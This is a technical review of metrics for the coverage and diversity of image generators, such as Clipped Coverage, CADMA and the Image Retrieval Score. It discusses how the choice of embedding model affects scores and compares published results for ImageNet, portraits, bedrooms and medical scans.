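
| Share of junk in the generated set | Coverage | Raw score before calibration | Clipped Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

A Clipped Coverage of 0.6 therefore means that the generator covers the real images about as well as a mixture of 60% real photographs and 40% junk. It doesn't mean that 40% of the generator's images are bad, since they could all look perfect but leave out part of the data.

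Salvy and colleagues tested the calibration on CIFAR-10, using DINOv2, a network that learned to embed images without labels. They put 2,500 photographs from each of the ten classes in the real set and another 2,500 in the set that stood in for a generator's output. Then they replaced a growing share of the second set with images of random noise. Of the coverage scores, only Clipped Coverage fell in a straight line. They also tested adding noise images to both sets at the same rate, which should leave the score unchanged. Clipped Coverage stayed near its maximum, but P-recall drifted.

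The straight line also appeared on ImageNet with 50,000 images per set. Over ten repetitions with different photographs, the standard deviation was at most 0.0082, so a difference of 0.01 between two generators could be due to chance.

A test with a missing class was less clear. Salvy and colleagues added up to 2,500 trucks to a real set of 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from eight other classes. The set compared with it had no trucks, and Clipped Coverage fell as more trucks were added to the real set. They report that the score responded even when trucks made up 0.00125% of the real set, but that would be a quarter of a truck. The percentages look a hundred times too small, and the smallest group was probably 25 trucks, or about 0.125%. Missing them should lower the score by only about 0.001. An evaluator comparing two generators could not tell such a small drop from sampling noise.

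Clipped Coverage can also rise when a generator becomes less varied. When Salvy and colleagues applied it to StyleGAN bedrooms at different truncation settings, the score rose as ψ decreased from 1.0 to 0.7, then fell at 0.5. Mild truncation moved generated images into crowded regions, where many real photographs had some matches but fewer than k, and the added matches there outweighed the losses elsewhere. A higher Clipped Coverage may therefore mean that the generator makes common images more often, even if it has lost some rare ones.

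### CADMA: one partner per image

Coverage and Clipped Coverage can both count one generated image as a match for many real ones. *CADMA* allows each image only one match. A generated image can match a real image if it lies in that image's neighbourhood, and an algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs. To limit the effect of outliers, no neighbourhood may have a radius above the average. The real and generated sets must be the same size. Finding the pairs adds about 1% to the computing time.

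The method produces three scores. The main score is the number of pairs divided by the number of real images. The dropping score is the share of real images that have a generated image in their neighbourhood but no partner. The collapse score is the number of generated images that lie in a real image's neighbourhood but have no partner, divided by the number of real images.

Suppose the reference set has five cats and five dogs, and the generator makes one cat and nine dogs. Assume every generated cat lies in the neighbourhoods of all the real cats, and likewise for dogs. Coverage is then 10/10. CADMA pairs the generated cat and five of the generated dogs with real images, so its main score is 6/10. Four real cats have no partner, which gives a dropping score of 4/10, and four surplus generated dogs give a collapse score of 4/10. The main score equals the 0.6 at the middle of the 2018 precision-recall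 curve for a generator with the same proportions, because both measure the overlap between the two distributions.

*CADMA* uses "dropping" and "collapse" more narrowly than most papers do. If the generator in the example made ten dogs and no cats, the main score and the collapse score would both be 5/10, but the dropping score would be zero because no real cat would have a generated image near it. Similarly, in the paper's test with seven artificial modes, the dropping score rose as six of the modes thinned out, then fell when they vanished. A low dropping score is therefore a good sign only if the main score is high.

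One-to-one pairing does not detect exact repetition. In the worked example on a line, a generator that makes six copies of one picture at 1 would still score 3/6, because the real images at 0, 1 and 2 could each pair with a different copy. The collapse score would show the three surplus copies, but it can miss repetition too. In the idealised case of real points spread over a high-dimensional sphere, copies of one image at the centre would lie in every real neighbourhood. Every real image would then get a partner, and both the dropping and collapse scores would be zero. Clipped Coverage would be 1, but the Image Retrieval Score would be close to zero because all the copies would hit the same training image.

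### Errors on CIFAR-10

*CADMA* reports how far each metric was from its target on damaged photograph sets. In one test, the researchers thinned out nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and filled their places with more photographs from the tenth, so the target fell from 1 to 0.1. In the other, the real set held six classes, and photographs from the remaining four gradually replaced generated ones until only two of the six were left. The target fell from 1 to 0.33. These are the average absolute errors:

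| Metric | Nine classes thinned out | Photographs from other classes as junk | Average, including two tests on artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved recall | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Symmetric recall | 0.227 | 0.175 | 0.191 |
| P-recall | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Recall cover | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| CADMA (main score) | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

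Coverage's error comes almost entirely from its weak response to proportions. For the test with nine thinned classes, the coin-toss formula predicts an average error of about 0.22 to 0.24, depending on how finely the researchers spaced the steps. The measured error was 0.239, which suggests that the formula works well for photographs when the gaps are whole classes that the embedding separates.

The gap between the top two metrics is too small to show which is better. Clipped Coverage did slightly better on one of the artificial tests, with an error of 0.020 against 0.023. The metrics also used different neighbourhood sizes, with k set to 70 for CADMA and 5 for coverage.

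Both metrics perform much better than the older ones, but their advantage depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Someone who only wants to know what a generator can produce at all would not count a high score in the test with thinned classes as an error.

### Trying different values of k on photographs

A perfect generator's scores rise with k, so when k varies, changes in score reflect both this shifting baseline and changes in what the metric detects. The supplement to *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* repeats the ImageNet class-removal test with k = 1. Scores for improved recall and coverage were low even with all the classes present, which the paper presents as a weakness of metrics that need a k. For coverage, a low score is expected at k = 1, because even a perfect generator would score only about 0.5.

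Vashist and colleagues also used k = 1, with 10,000 real ImageNet photographs as the reference set. When 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 other real photographs stood in for generated images, improved recall was 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50. The experiment also checks the coin-toss formula, because one part of the paper's symmetric precision is coverage with the two sets swapped. The formula predicts 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17 for that coverage, and the measured symmetric precision matched these values to two decimal places.

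Vashist and colleagues consider it a fault that improved recall stayed flat, because more photographs should cover the reference set more closely. A larger set does cover it more closely, but recall is supposed to describe the generator, and taking more samples doesn't improve the generator. Vashist and colleagues propose dropping the threshold and reporting the average distance from each real image to its closest generated one. This distance fell from 10.57 to 9.56 as the set grew from 10,000 photographs to 50,000. The measure needs no k, but it depends on the sample size, and a reader can't translate a distance of 9.56 into a share of missing images.

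Salvy and colleagues varied k while comparing real portraits with 50,000 faces generated by a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image. The scores rose with k, as they must for improved recall and coverage. Clipped Coverage changed relatively little, probably because its calibration takes k into account. The choice of metric mattered at least as much as the choice of k. With each metric's usual settings, the same generated faces scored 0.40 on improved recall, 0.46 on recall cover, 0.58 on coverage and 0.69 on P-recall.

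*CADMA* chose its k using undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs, for which the main score should be close to 1. Small values of k gave scores that were too low, because many images had no available partner. The score was stable for k from about 40 to 80, and the researchers chose 70. Like the criterion used to choose k = 5 for coverage, this one does not test whether the metric can still detect small gaps.

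The CIFAR-10 sets had 2,500 photographs per class, so a neighbourhood that reaches to the 70th neighbour takes in the equivalent of 2.8% of a class. A variety with 70 or fewer photographs, such as biplanes among the aircraft, is too small to fill its own neighbourhoods, so they will usually include ordinary aircraft as well. *CADMA* used k = 20 with 25 real photographs per class to measure ImageNet generators. Each neighbourhood then takes in the equivalent of four-fifths of a class, and the cap on the radius only partly limits this. A generator could therefore lose much of the variety within a class with little effect on the score. Because k changed from 70 to 20, we also cannot use the errors in the table above to judge how accurate the ImageNet measurements are.

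### Whole classes are the easy case

Removing a class is convenient because the photographs are already labelled. A missing class is also the kind of gap that embedding models are best at revealing. Inception-v3, for example, was trained to tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart, so it tends to place different classes in different regions of its embedding space. Its training did not require it to separate side views of dogs from front views. A metric that passes a class-removal test could therefore still fail to detect that a generator never makes side views.

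The three papers tested gaps within a class or mode only on artificial points. The supplement to *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* reports a two-dimensional test with six classes and five subclasses. The Image Retrieval Score was close to the right value whether classes or subclasses were missing, but clusters are easy to separate in two dimensions. Salvy and colleagues compared two elongated clouds of points that shared a centre but pointed in different directions. Clipped Coverage fell to zero as the number of dimensions grew, which is correct because the clouds hardly overlap in high dimensions. Neither result shows whether an embedding model separates the varieties within a class of photographs.

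*CADMA* gives some examples from photographs. Its method, applied to StyleGAN-XL, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, identified old-fashioned aircraft and roosters as missing, ostrich-like birds as too rare, and red cars as too common. These differences within classes seem plausible, but nobody knows everything StyleGAN-XL leaves out, so we can't tell from these examples how many gaps the method missed. A proper test would need finer labels. For instance, a researcher could remove every face with glasses from a labelled set of portraits and check whether the score fell by the right amount.

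Noise images are also easy to detect because they look nothing like photographs. The calibration of Clipped Coverage assumes that junk always falls outside the real neighbourhoods, but a generator's failures, such as a bedroom with a distorted lamp, are usually closer to real photographs, and some will fall inside. *CADMA*'s junk consisted of photographs from other classes, which are more realistic than noise, and Clipped Coverage still had an average error of only 0.045.

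Vashist and colleagues took 5,000 varied images from the web and made a corrupted copy of each by adding noise to a compressed version. They used the originals as the real set and the copies as the generated set. At the strongest setting the damage was plainly visible, yet coverage was 0.99 and improved recall was 1.00, using DINOv2 and k = 3. High coverage is defensible here, since every picture had a recognisable copy. But with only 5,000 varied images, even the closest neighbours are far apart, so a generator could lose a lot of detail before its copies fell outside the neighbourhoods these metrics use.

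Researchers also tend to test their metrics on gaps that suit those metrics. Dombrowski and colleagues removed classes and found that their score worked best. Salvy and colleagues added noise and got the straight-line response they had calibrated their metric to produce. *CADMA* used tests whose target was the overlap between the two sets, which is what its main score measures. Clipped Coverage has the best independent support, because a competing paper ran it on new tests and found it more accurate than every metric except the paper's own. The Image Retrieval Score has no comparable support from these papers, since neither Salvy and colleagues nor *CADMA* included it in their comparisons.

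## How the embedding model changes the score

A difference between two images affects a coverage score only if the embedding model encodes it. Differences in pose, background, skin tone or artistic style are easily lost, because a network can classify the object in a photograph correctly without encoding them.

### How a difference disappears

Training a network to name objects rewards it for giving a spaniel the same label from the front and from the side. Suppose half the dogs in a reference set face the camera and half stand side-on, and a generator makes only dogs that face the camera. If the embedding ignores pose, expected coverage with k = 5 is about 0.97, the same as for the generator that made only red cars. If the embedding puts the two poses far apart, the generated dogs cover only the front views, and coverage is about 0.50. An embedding that encodes pose weakly could give any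 score in between, depending on how wide the gap between the poses is relative to the neighbourhoods.

Networks trained in other ways lose different information. Many learn without labels by matching two altered versions of the same photograph, which makes them less sensitive to whatever the alterations change, such as colour or framing. CLIP learns from captions, which seldom mention texture or fine detail.

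Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, measured the variety of photographs within a single ImageNet class using embeddings from different networks. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct images a set contains, without a reference set. For 100 photographs of one class, the average score was 28 with ConvNeXt (a newer classifier), 16 with DINOv2, 14 with CLIP and 6 with Inception-v3.

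These numbers do not directly measure errors in coverage. The Vendi score, as used here, depends on the angles between embeddings. Adding the same large vector to every embedding makes the angles tiny and brings the score close to 1, but it does not change which embeddings are nearest neighbours by straight-line distance. This may be why MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored only 1.1 although its nearest neighbours are often sensible.

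Dombrowski and colleagues give an example of two embeddings producing different but equally reasonable matches. DINOv2, which puts more weight on composition, may retrieve a picture of a woman standing in front of a board, while CLIP retrieves a picture of a woman who looks similar. A generator that made the right people in the wrong settings could therefore score better with CLIP than with DINOv2.

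### VGG-16 and networks with random weights

For improved recall (2019), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a late layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The BigGAN researchers had shown that nearest neighbours in this layer's embeddings were pictures of similar things. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried a combination of earlier layers, which other researchers had found to match people's judgements of corrupted images. The late layer worked considerably better, presumably because it puts less weight on exact spatial arrangement. Even a large sample of photographs rarely contains two with nearly the same layout, so an embedding that closely preserved layout would produce few matches. Improved recall therefore ignores some variety in layout by design.

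To show how ImageNet features fail on images unlike photographs, Naeem and colleagues scored a generator of spectrograms (pictures of sound) of spoken digits. With a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the generator's improved recall was 0.029 and its coverage 0.020, although the team judged that the samples covered a range of digits, but not very realistically. When they switched to a VGG-16 with random weights and an output of 64 numbers instead of 4,096, the same samples scored 0.572 for improved recall and 0.653 for coverage.

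A network with random weights can be useful because its filters still respond to edges, shapes and layout, and training has not biased it toward the objects in ImageNet. But a higher score is not evidence of a better embedding, since an embedding that mapped every image to the same point would produce a coverage of 1.

When Naeem and colleagues gradually replaced the other nine handwritten digits in the generated set with 0s, coverage in the random embedding fell gradually, so that embedding must separate the digits at least partly. On StyleGAN faces, scores from the random and trained networks followed the same trend as truncation changed.

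Random embeddings are less suited to judging content. In one of Dombrowski and colleagues' examples, a randomly initialised network matched an image of a dog on a white background to one of a child on a beach, apparently because the dog and the child formed similar triangular shapes.

### The case for DINOv2

Stein and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They collected images from 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, portraits or bedrooms, up to 100,000 from each, and computed 17 metrics with up to nine embedding models. They also paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether images were real. Each participant saw an equal mix of real images and images from one generator, practicing on 40 before judging 200 more. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a generator whose images nobody could tell from real ones would have an error rate of 50%.

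Diffusion models fooled people more often than GANs on every collection except portraits, where the two types were about level. FID often favoured the GANs. The disagreement largely went away when Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2. These two pairs show the pattern:

| Generator | Type | Human error rate | FID (Inception-v3) | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 |
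|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet | GAN | 15% | 2.9 | 215 |
| LDM, ImageNet | Diffusion | 31% | 4.3 | 112 |
| Diffusion-Projected GAN, bedrooms | GAN | 15% | 1.8 | 548 |
| ADM, bedrooms | Diffusion | 39% | 2.2 | 60 |

Lower distances are better, but the two distance columns have different scales. In each pair, the GAN has the better FID, but the diffusion model does better on the other two measures. Stein and colleagues conclude that evaluating with Inception features is unfair to diffusion models.

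To find out why, they made heatmaps showing which parts of an image most affected the distance. With Inception-v3, these parts were mostly outside the person's face in portraits and were usually a single object in bedrooms. ConvNeXt had similar problems despite its newer design and larger set of labels. CLIP's heatmaps highlighted the main objects, and DINOv2's also highlighted the image's overall structure. The team recommends DINOv2 for all such metrics, partly because of these heatmaps and partly because its distances agreed with the human judgements.

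Neither reason concerns variety. Participants judged one picture at a time, so a generator that repeated a single flawless photograph could in principle reach 50%. A strongly guided version of DiT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, fooled people more often than a lightly guided version (33% against 29%), although the strongly guided version's images were visibly less varied within each class.

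Stein and colleagues designed the experiment to measure realism alone, and differences in variety did not seem to explain why its results disagreed with FID. GigaGAN, a large GAN, matched the real images' variety within classes less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID than several of them. The researchers also checked whether people mistake unusual real photographs for fakes, which would have penalised varied generators. They found no such link for ImageNet or portraits, and a weak one for bedrooms that disappeared after they removed the 6% of real images that people most often called fake, some of which were computer-rendered scenes.

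With DINOv2, coverage partly follows realism. In the paper's figures for eight bedroom generators, coverage has a correlation of 0.92 with the human error rate. Stein and colleagues count this against recall and coverage, because they think a measure of diversity should not track realism. This objection is only partly convincing, because a better generator may well be both more realistic and more varied. But a distorted image can also fall outside every real neighbourhood, which lowers coverage even if the generated images include every kind of bedroom. The Projected GAN's coverage of 0.24 could reflect either distortion or a lack of variety.

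A better embedding also doesn't fix a flaw in the scoring rule. With DINOv2, strong guidance lowered DiT's improved recall from 0.84 to 0.60, but coverage rose from 0.94 to 0.95, so coverage alone would not have shown the loss of variety.

### Nine networks and five image collections

Dombrowski and colleagues tested nine embedding networks on real images only, using five collections: ImageNet, portraits, celebrity videos, chest X-rays and heart ultrasound videos. As in the first step of their Image Retrieval Score, they counted how many different training images each network matched to the test images. They also recorded how often each network chose the same match as a majority of the nine. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results across the five collections.

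| Embedding model | Training task | Training images hit | Same match as the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Match altered versions of an image | 82–85% | 14–48% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 77–84% | 35–93% |
| ConvNeXt | Name objects | 57–73% | 78–98% |
| data2vec | Predict the features of hidden parts | 53–82% | 2–9% |
| DINOv2 | Match altered versions, some with hidden parts | 74–87% | 78–93% |
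| Inception-v3 | Name objects | 72–75% | 65–80% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts | 77–83% | 87–96% |
| SwAV | Put altered versions in the same cluster | 71–76% | 89–100% |
| Inception-v3 with random weights | None | 85–88% | 12–65% |

Dombrowski and colleagues compare the hits with an ideal of 97%. That figure appears to be a mistake, because the formula gives 90% for the stated 3,000 training images and 7,000 test images, and would give 97% only with 2,000 training images. Every network falls short of both figures on every collection, so real images look less varied than they should. The researchers call this shortfall a "measurement gap" and attribute it to networks squeezing different images into too small a part of the embedding space.

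The networks may not cause the whole gap, since even a perfect embedding could give only 79% at the stated sample sizes, by the earlier calculation for random points on a line. The network with random weights had the smallest gap on four of the five collections and came second to DINOv2 on ImageNet, so the number of hits shows how evenly the matches spread over the training images, not whether the matches make sense. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest looking for an embedding that maximises the measured variety of real data, but this criterion alone would often favour an untrained network.

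The results also depend on the distance formula. In the earlier ImageNet test with two held-out photographs per training photograph, data2vec came last with straight-line distance, at 41%, and first with cosine distance, at 73%. DINOv2 scored 67% with both.

To choose an embedding for their own score, the researchers compared the closest training image found by each of nine networks. They treated a match as correct if at least five networks picked the same image. This happened for only 3.4% of ImageNet photographs, and for almost 40% no two networks picked the same image. Majorities were most common, at 19%, for the celebrity videos, which contain many nearly identical frames. For ultrasound, only 23 images, or 0.3%, had a majority.

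SwAV agreed with the majority most often on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, ImageNet, it agreed 89% of the time, slightly behind ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. Because their score already corrects for the measurement gap, Dombrowski and colleagues felt free to choose the network whose matches were easiest to interpret, which was SwAV.

This is a weak test of correctness. Each network's own vote counts toward the majority it is judged against, and networks with similar training can miss the same features. Stein and colleagues found that SwAV's heatmaps overlapped strongly with those of the classifiers, but that its Fréchet distances agreed relatively poorly with human judgements of realism. The vote also can't test the networks on the more than 96% of ImageNet photographs that had no majority. If eight networks ignored lighting and one encoded it, that one could repeatedly be outvoted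 even though it recorded more of the variety.

data2vec was almost always in the minority, but it did well on a different test. Stein and colleagues used an existing set of human judgements about which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. Distances from MAE and data2vec agreed with these judgements best. An embedding can evidently be good at comparing small distortions and poor at finding another photograph of the same kind of thing.

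### When the embedding reverses a ranking

Changing the embedding can reverse a ranking on coverage. Suppose the reference set contains red and blue cars, each photographed from the front and the side. Generator A makes only red cars, from both angles. Generator B makes cars of both colours, but only from the front. In an embedding that encodes angle but not colour, A covers the whole reference set and B covers half of it. In an embedding that encodes colour but not angle, the results are reversed.

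The Fréchet distances in the table of GANs and diffusion models reverse in this way, even though both columns use the same generated images. The Vendi score, one of the measures of variety that Stein and colleagues used, also reversed when they computed it for 50,000 images pooled from all ImageNet classes. With Inception-v3, strongly guided DiT scored 130 and the lightly guided version 89, which suggests that strong guidance increased variety. With DINOv2, the strongly guided version scored 672 and the lightly guided version 689. When they computed the score for each class separately, the lightly guided version scored higher with every network except data2vec, where the two tied. Inception's pooled score probably rose because strong guidance made the classes more distinct from one another.

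There is less evidence that changing the embedding model reverses rankings by recall or coverage. With Inception-v3, Dombrowski and colleagues measured a coverage of 0.91 for ADM on ImageNet and 0.85 for DiT. With DINOv2, Stein and colleagues measured between 0.72 and 0.86 for three versions of ADM, and 0.94 and 0.95 for the two versions of DiT. DiT therefore ranked below ADM with Inception-v3 and above it with DINOv2. The improved recall metric showed no such reversal.

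But besides using different embeddings, the two teams scored different sets of generated images, used different sample sizes, and may have used different guidance settings. Neither paper reports a reversal in recall or coverage when the same images are scored in two embeddings. Stein and colleagues have released their images and code, so testing for one would take little work.

### Medical images and the choice of layer

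Brain scans look unlike anything in ImageNet, and the details that matter in them can be small. For M3-Score, Nishankar and colleagues therefore used RadioDINO, a network trained without labels on about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They compared it with Inception-v3 and CLIP by measuring each scan's distance from the average real scan. A generated scan was farther from that average than a real one 82% of the time with RadioDINO, 56% with Inception-v3 and 58% with CLIP, where guessing would give 50%.

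When the researchers added strong noise to tumours, RadioDINO's distances changed 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as when they added the same noise to healthy tissue. The ratio for Inception-v3 was about 1.1. But RadioDINO was less sensitive to weaker noise, which changed Inception-v3's distance but left RadioDINO's at zero.

In one of the team's tests, changing the embedding model also reversed a ranking. They compared real brain MRI with two generated sets, one of brain MRI from a weak generator and one of chest CT. The chest scans should be further from the real brain MRI. They were further with RadioDINO (0.398 against 0.216) and with FID, but closer with CLIP (0.664 against 0.737). These are overall distances, not coverage scores. The weak generator's images also came from a different type of MRI sequence than the real ones, so the CLIP result may reflect that difference rather than image quality.

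A single network can also supply several embeddings, because each layer encodes an image differently. RadioDINO has twelve main layers, called blocks. M3-Score computes coverage from the fourth block, which retains spatial and structural variation. Its test for copying must tell individual scans apart, so it uses the ninth block, which keeps enough detail to do that. M3-Score measures the overall distance between real and generated scans at the twelfth block, where the content is most abstract. Nishankar and colleagues chose these blocks in advance instead of picking the ones with the best results.

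Kynkäänniemi and colleagues made the opposite choice for photographs, preferring a late layer because it discarded spatial arrangement. The two choices are compatible because brain scans are all roughly aligned, while street photographs seldom share a layout. Close matches in layout are therefore common among brain scans, and small differences in structure may be the variety that matters.

The experimental support for the fourth block is modest. When the researchers removed up to 80% of the generated scans, coverage fell most in the early blocks, by 0.38 in the first and 0.23 in the fourth, compared with only 0.04 in the tenth and eleventh. But the small falls in later blocks may only mean that coverage there was already low. The researchers also removed scans at random, which thins out every kind of scan equally, so the test can't show whether the fourth block would reveal that a generator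 had stopped producing one kind of tumour. Their copying test worked equally well at every depth, so it gives no reason to prefer the ninth block.

### Three remedies

Salvy and colleagues, who tested Clipped Coverage with DINOv2, call the choice of embedding an open question, but researchers have suggested several ways to reduce the effect of a poor choice.

An evaluator can compute the score with several embeddings. If the ranking of two generators changes between embeddings, it depends on which differences the evaluator cares about. If the ranking stays the same, it is more credible, but only to the extent that the networks fail to detect different things. Agreement between Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt would mean little, since both were trained to classify objects. Different versions of the same model can also give different results. Stein and colleagues found that Fréchet distances from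 smaller versions of CLIP agreed much less well with human judgements than those from larger ones.

Another approach is to join several embeddings into one long vector, as DreamSim does with three networks fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. Joining them can hide a difference that only one network encodes, as in the benchmark's check where only one dimension among many differed.

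A second option is an embedding made for the task. For heart ultrasound, Dombrowski and colleagues tried two networks trained to recognise whether two frames came from the same video. With two test frames per training frame, these hit 81% and 82% of the training frames, close to the ideal of 86%. The best general-purpose option, the network with random weights, hit 73%. But training a network to recognise a video tends to make its embedding less sensitive to whatever changes within the video, such as the phase of the heartbeat. The score could therefore fail to penalise a generator that always showed the heart at the same phase.

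Training the embedding model on the right kind of image is not enough either. Nishankar and colleagues cite a study of sixteen medical image generators by Woodland and colleagues, in which rankings based on ImageNet networks agreed with experts better than rankings based on classifiers trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical images. RadioDINO was trained on the same collection without labels, so its results may be better, but an evaluator would have to check that for each task.

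The last remedy is to divide a generator's score by the score of real images, as the Image Retrieval Score does. This corrects for an embedding model's general tendency to make images look less varied than they are, but a generator can still score higher than real images. Dombrowski and colleagues built a generator that takes the Inception embedding of a training image as input, which steers it towards each training image in turn. Its corrected score on portraits was 1.51, or 151% of the measured variety of real portraits. The division also cannot recover a difference that the embedding did not encode, such as skin tone.

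## Measurements of generators with a known training set

When a generator's training images are public, an evaluator can use them as the reference set. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published the first results for improved recall in 2019. Under full truncation, a StyleGAN trained on portraits produced the same face every time, so recall was zero, although precision was high. As they reduced the truncation, recall rose and precision fell. When they removed a layer that StyleGAN's designers had added to increase variety, recall fell and precision rose.

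They then scored BigGAN on single ImageNet classes, comparing all of a class's training images (about 1,300) with an equal number of generated ones. Lemons and broccoli had very low recall but good FID. FID depends only on the mean and covariance, and because photographs of lemons resemble one another, a generator can miss much of their variety without changing either very much. For the classes that BigGAN's designers had listed as difficult, such as those with unaligned human faces, the generated images looked worse but were more varied, and recall was higher.

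### Larger models on ImageNet

Dombrowski and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each of thirteen ImageNet models. They computed FID, coverage and improved recall with Inception-v3, and their own Image Retrieval Score with SwAV. EDM-2 is a family of diffusion models in six sizes, and MAR generates an image piece by piece.

| Model | FID | Improved recall | Coverage | Image Retrieval Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
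| EDM-2-XS | 3.79 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| EDM-2-S | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| EDM-2-M | 3.30 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| EDM-2-L | 2.90 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| EDM-2-XL | 2.92 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| EDM-2-XXL | 2.87 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| MAR-B | 3.79 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| MAR-L | 3.30 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| MAR-H | 3.11 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| ADM | 6.01 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| DiT-XL/2 (256 pixels) | 22.15 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
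| DiT-XL/2 (512 pixels) | 22.99 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Latent diffusion (LDM) | 26.09 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

From EDM-2-XS to EDM-2-XL, coverage rises only from 0.95 to 0.97 and improved recall from 0.65 to 0.71, but the Image Retrieval Score rises from 0.46 to 0.77. With k = 5 and equal sample sizes, a perfect generator would have a coverage of about 0.97. EDM-2-S already reaches that value, so coverage can't show whether the larger models are better.

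Scores on improved recall had more room to rise, but less than it seems, because real photographs scored only about 0.8 against other real photographs in the same team's class-removal test. If that baseline roughly applies here, EDM-2-XS reaches about 80% of the achievable score and EDM-2-XL about 90%.

Models with the same score on one metric can also score differently on another. MAR-L and EDM-2-XL both have an improved recall of 0.71, but their Image Retrieval Scores are 0.56 and 0.77.

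### What the 77% measures

Dombrowski and colleagues take EDM-2-XL's 0.77 to mean that even the best model learned only 77% of its training data. At this sample size, though, the score comes down to a comparison of repeats, meaning generated images whose closest training image has already been hit. When *n* draws fall evenly on a much larger number *s* of training images, the expected number of repeats is about n²/(2s), and the estimate of *s* is therefore inversely proportional to the number of repeats. The corrected score divides the generator's estimate by the one for an equal number of real photographs, which leaves

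$$\text{corrected score} \approx \frac{\text{repeats among real photographs}}{\text{repeats among generated images}}$$

EDM-2-XL's score of 0.77 means that its images produced about 1.3 times as many repeats as real photographs did. EDM-2-XS's images produced about 2.2 times as many, and latent diffusion's about six times as many.

But a generator that could reach every training image, and reached half of them about 3.4 times as often as the other half, would also score 0.77. The result is good evidence that EDM-2-XL's output is more concentrated than real photographs, at least in SwAV's embedding space, but it isn't evidence that the model can't reach 23% of the training images.

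The concentration is probably within classes. Dombrowski and colleagues requested equal numbers of images from all 1,000 classes, so the models could not produce more images of the easy ones.

The difference between EDM-2-XXL's score of 0.75 and the smaller EDM-2-XL's 0.77 could be due to chance, because a count of about a thousand repeats varies randomly by about 3%. The rise from 0.46 to 0.77 is far too large to be explained this way.

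Generated images are also less varied than real ones by the Vendi score, which needs no reference set. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports that, with DINOv2, real ImageNet photographs scored 2,534 and the most varied of six generators scored 2,280. For portraits the scores were 513 and 344, and for bedrooms 275 and 239. Varied but poor images also raise the Vendi score, so the shortfall among realistic images may be larger.

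### The maximum of 1.0 in the Clipped Coverage paper

The maximum score of 1.0 that Salvy and colleagues report on ImageNet is for Clipped Density, their measure of realism, not Clipped Coverage, so it does not contradict the 77% result. A strongly guided DiT received this score, which would have been above 1 without the cap. The paper gives the maxima for all four image collections together as the range "for our metrics", but they match its Clipped Density results: 0.39 for CIFAR-10, 0.42 for portraits, 0.73 for bedrooms and 1.00 for ImageNet. Salvy and colleagues did not test EDM-2, so none of their results confirm or contradict the 77%.

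They suggest that the maxima reflect the size of the training set, and they list ImageNet at 14 million images, which is the size of the full collection. These generators were trained on the 1,000-class version, which has about 1.28 million images, slightly fewer than the 1.5 million they list for bedrooms. Without the strongly guided DiT, the highest Clipped Density on ImageNet is 0.74, almost the same as for bedrooms. The pattern may therefore be real, but the evidence is weak because there are only four collections, and they also differ in subject and resolution.

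### Six generators, four rankings

Stein and colleagues released the images from their 2023 comparison, so later papers have scored the same images with other metrics. The first three columns below come from Farnia and colleagues, and the last comes from *CADMA*. All four columns use DINOv2. RQ-Transformer builds an image from a sequence of discrete codes. The last three models are GANs.

| Generator | Improved recall | Coverage | Vendi score | CADMA (main score) |
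|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.79 | 0.89 | 2,280 | 0.49 |
| Latent diffusion (LDM) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 2,155 | 0.76 |
| RQ-Transformer | 0.76 | 0.59 | 2,214 | 0.41 |
| GigaGAN | 0.74 | 0.70 | 2,174 | 0.55 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.74 | 0.96 | 2,210 | 0.57 |
| BigGAN | 0.44 | 0.57 | 1,655 | 0.46 |

ADM ranks first on improved recall and the Vendi score, StyleGAN-XL on coverage, and latent diffusion on CADMA. BigGAN ranks last on three of these four metrics.

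The two metrics disagree most on RQ-Transformer and StyleGAN-XL, which have almost the same improved recall but coverage of 0.59 and 0.96. Both metrics use the same images and embedding, so the disagreement must come from their scoring rules. The likely explanation is RQ-Transformer's poor realism. It has the lowest precision of the eleven ImageNet generators in *CADMA*, and unrealistic images that are far apart have large spheres, which raise improved recall but not coverage.

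StyleGAN-XL's coverage of 0.96 is harder to believe, since it would make the model nearly perfect. People mistook its images for real ones only 15% of the time, and its Fréchet distance with DINOv2 was almost twice that of latent diffusion. *CADMA*'s results allow a rough check, because its main score and dropping score add up to coverage with capped neighbourhoods, which is 0.79 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.73 for RQ-Transformer. *CADMA* used k = 20 and 25,000 images in each set, so its values should not match the others exactly, but most of the gap between the two models disappears. StyleGAN-XL is also level with GigaGAN by this measure, instead of far ahead of it.

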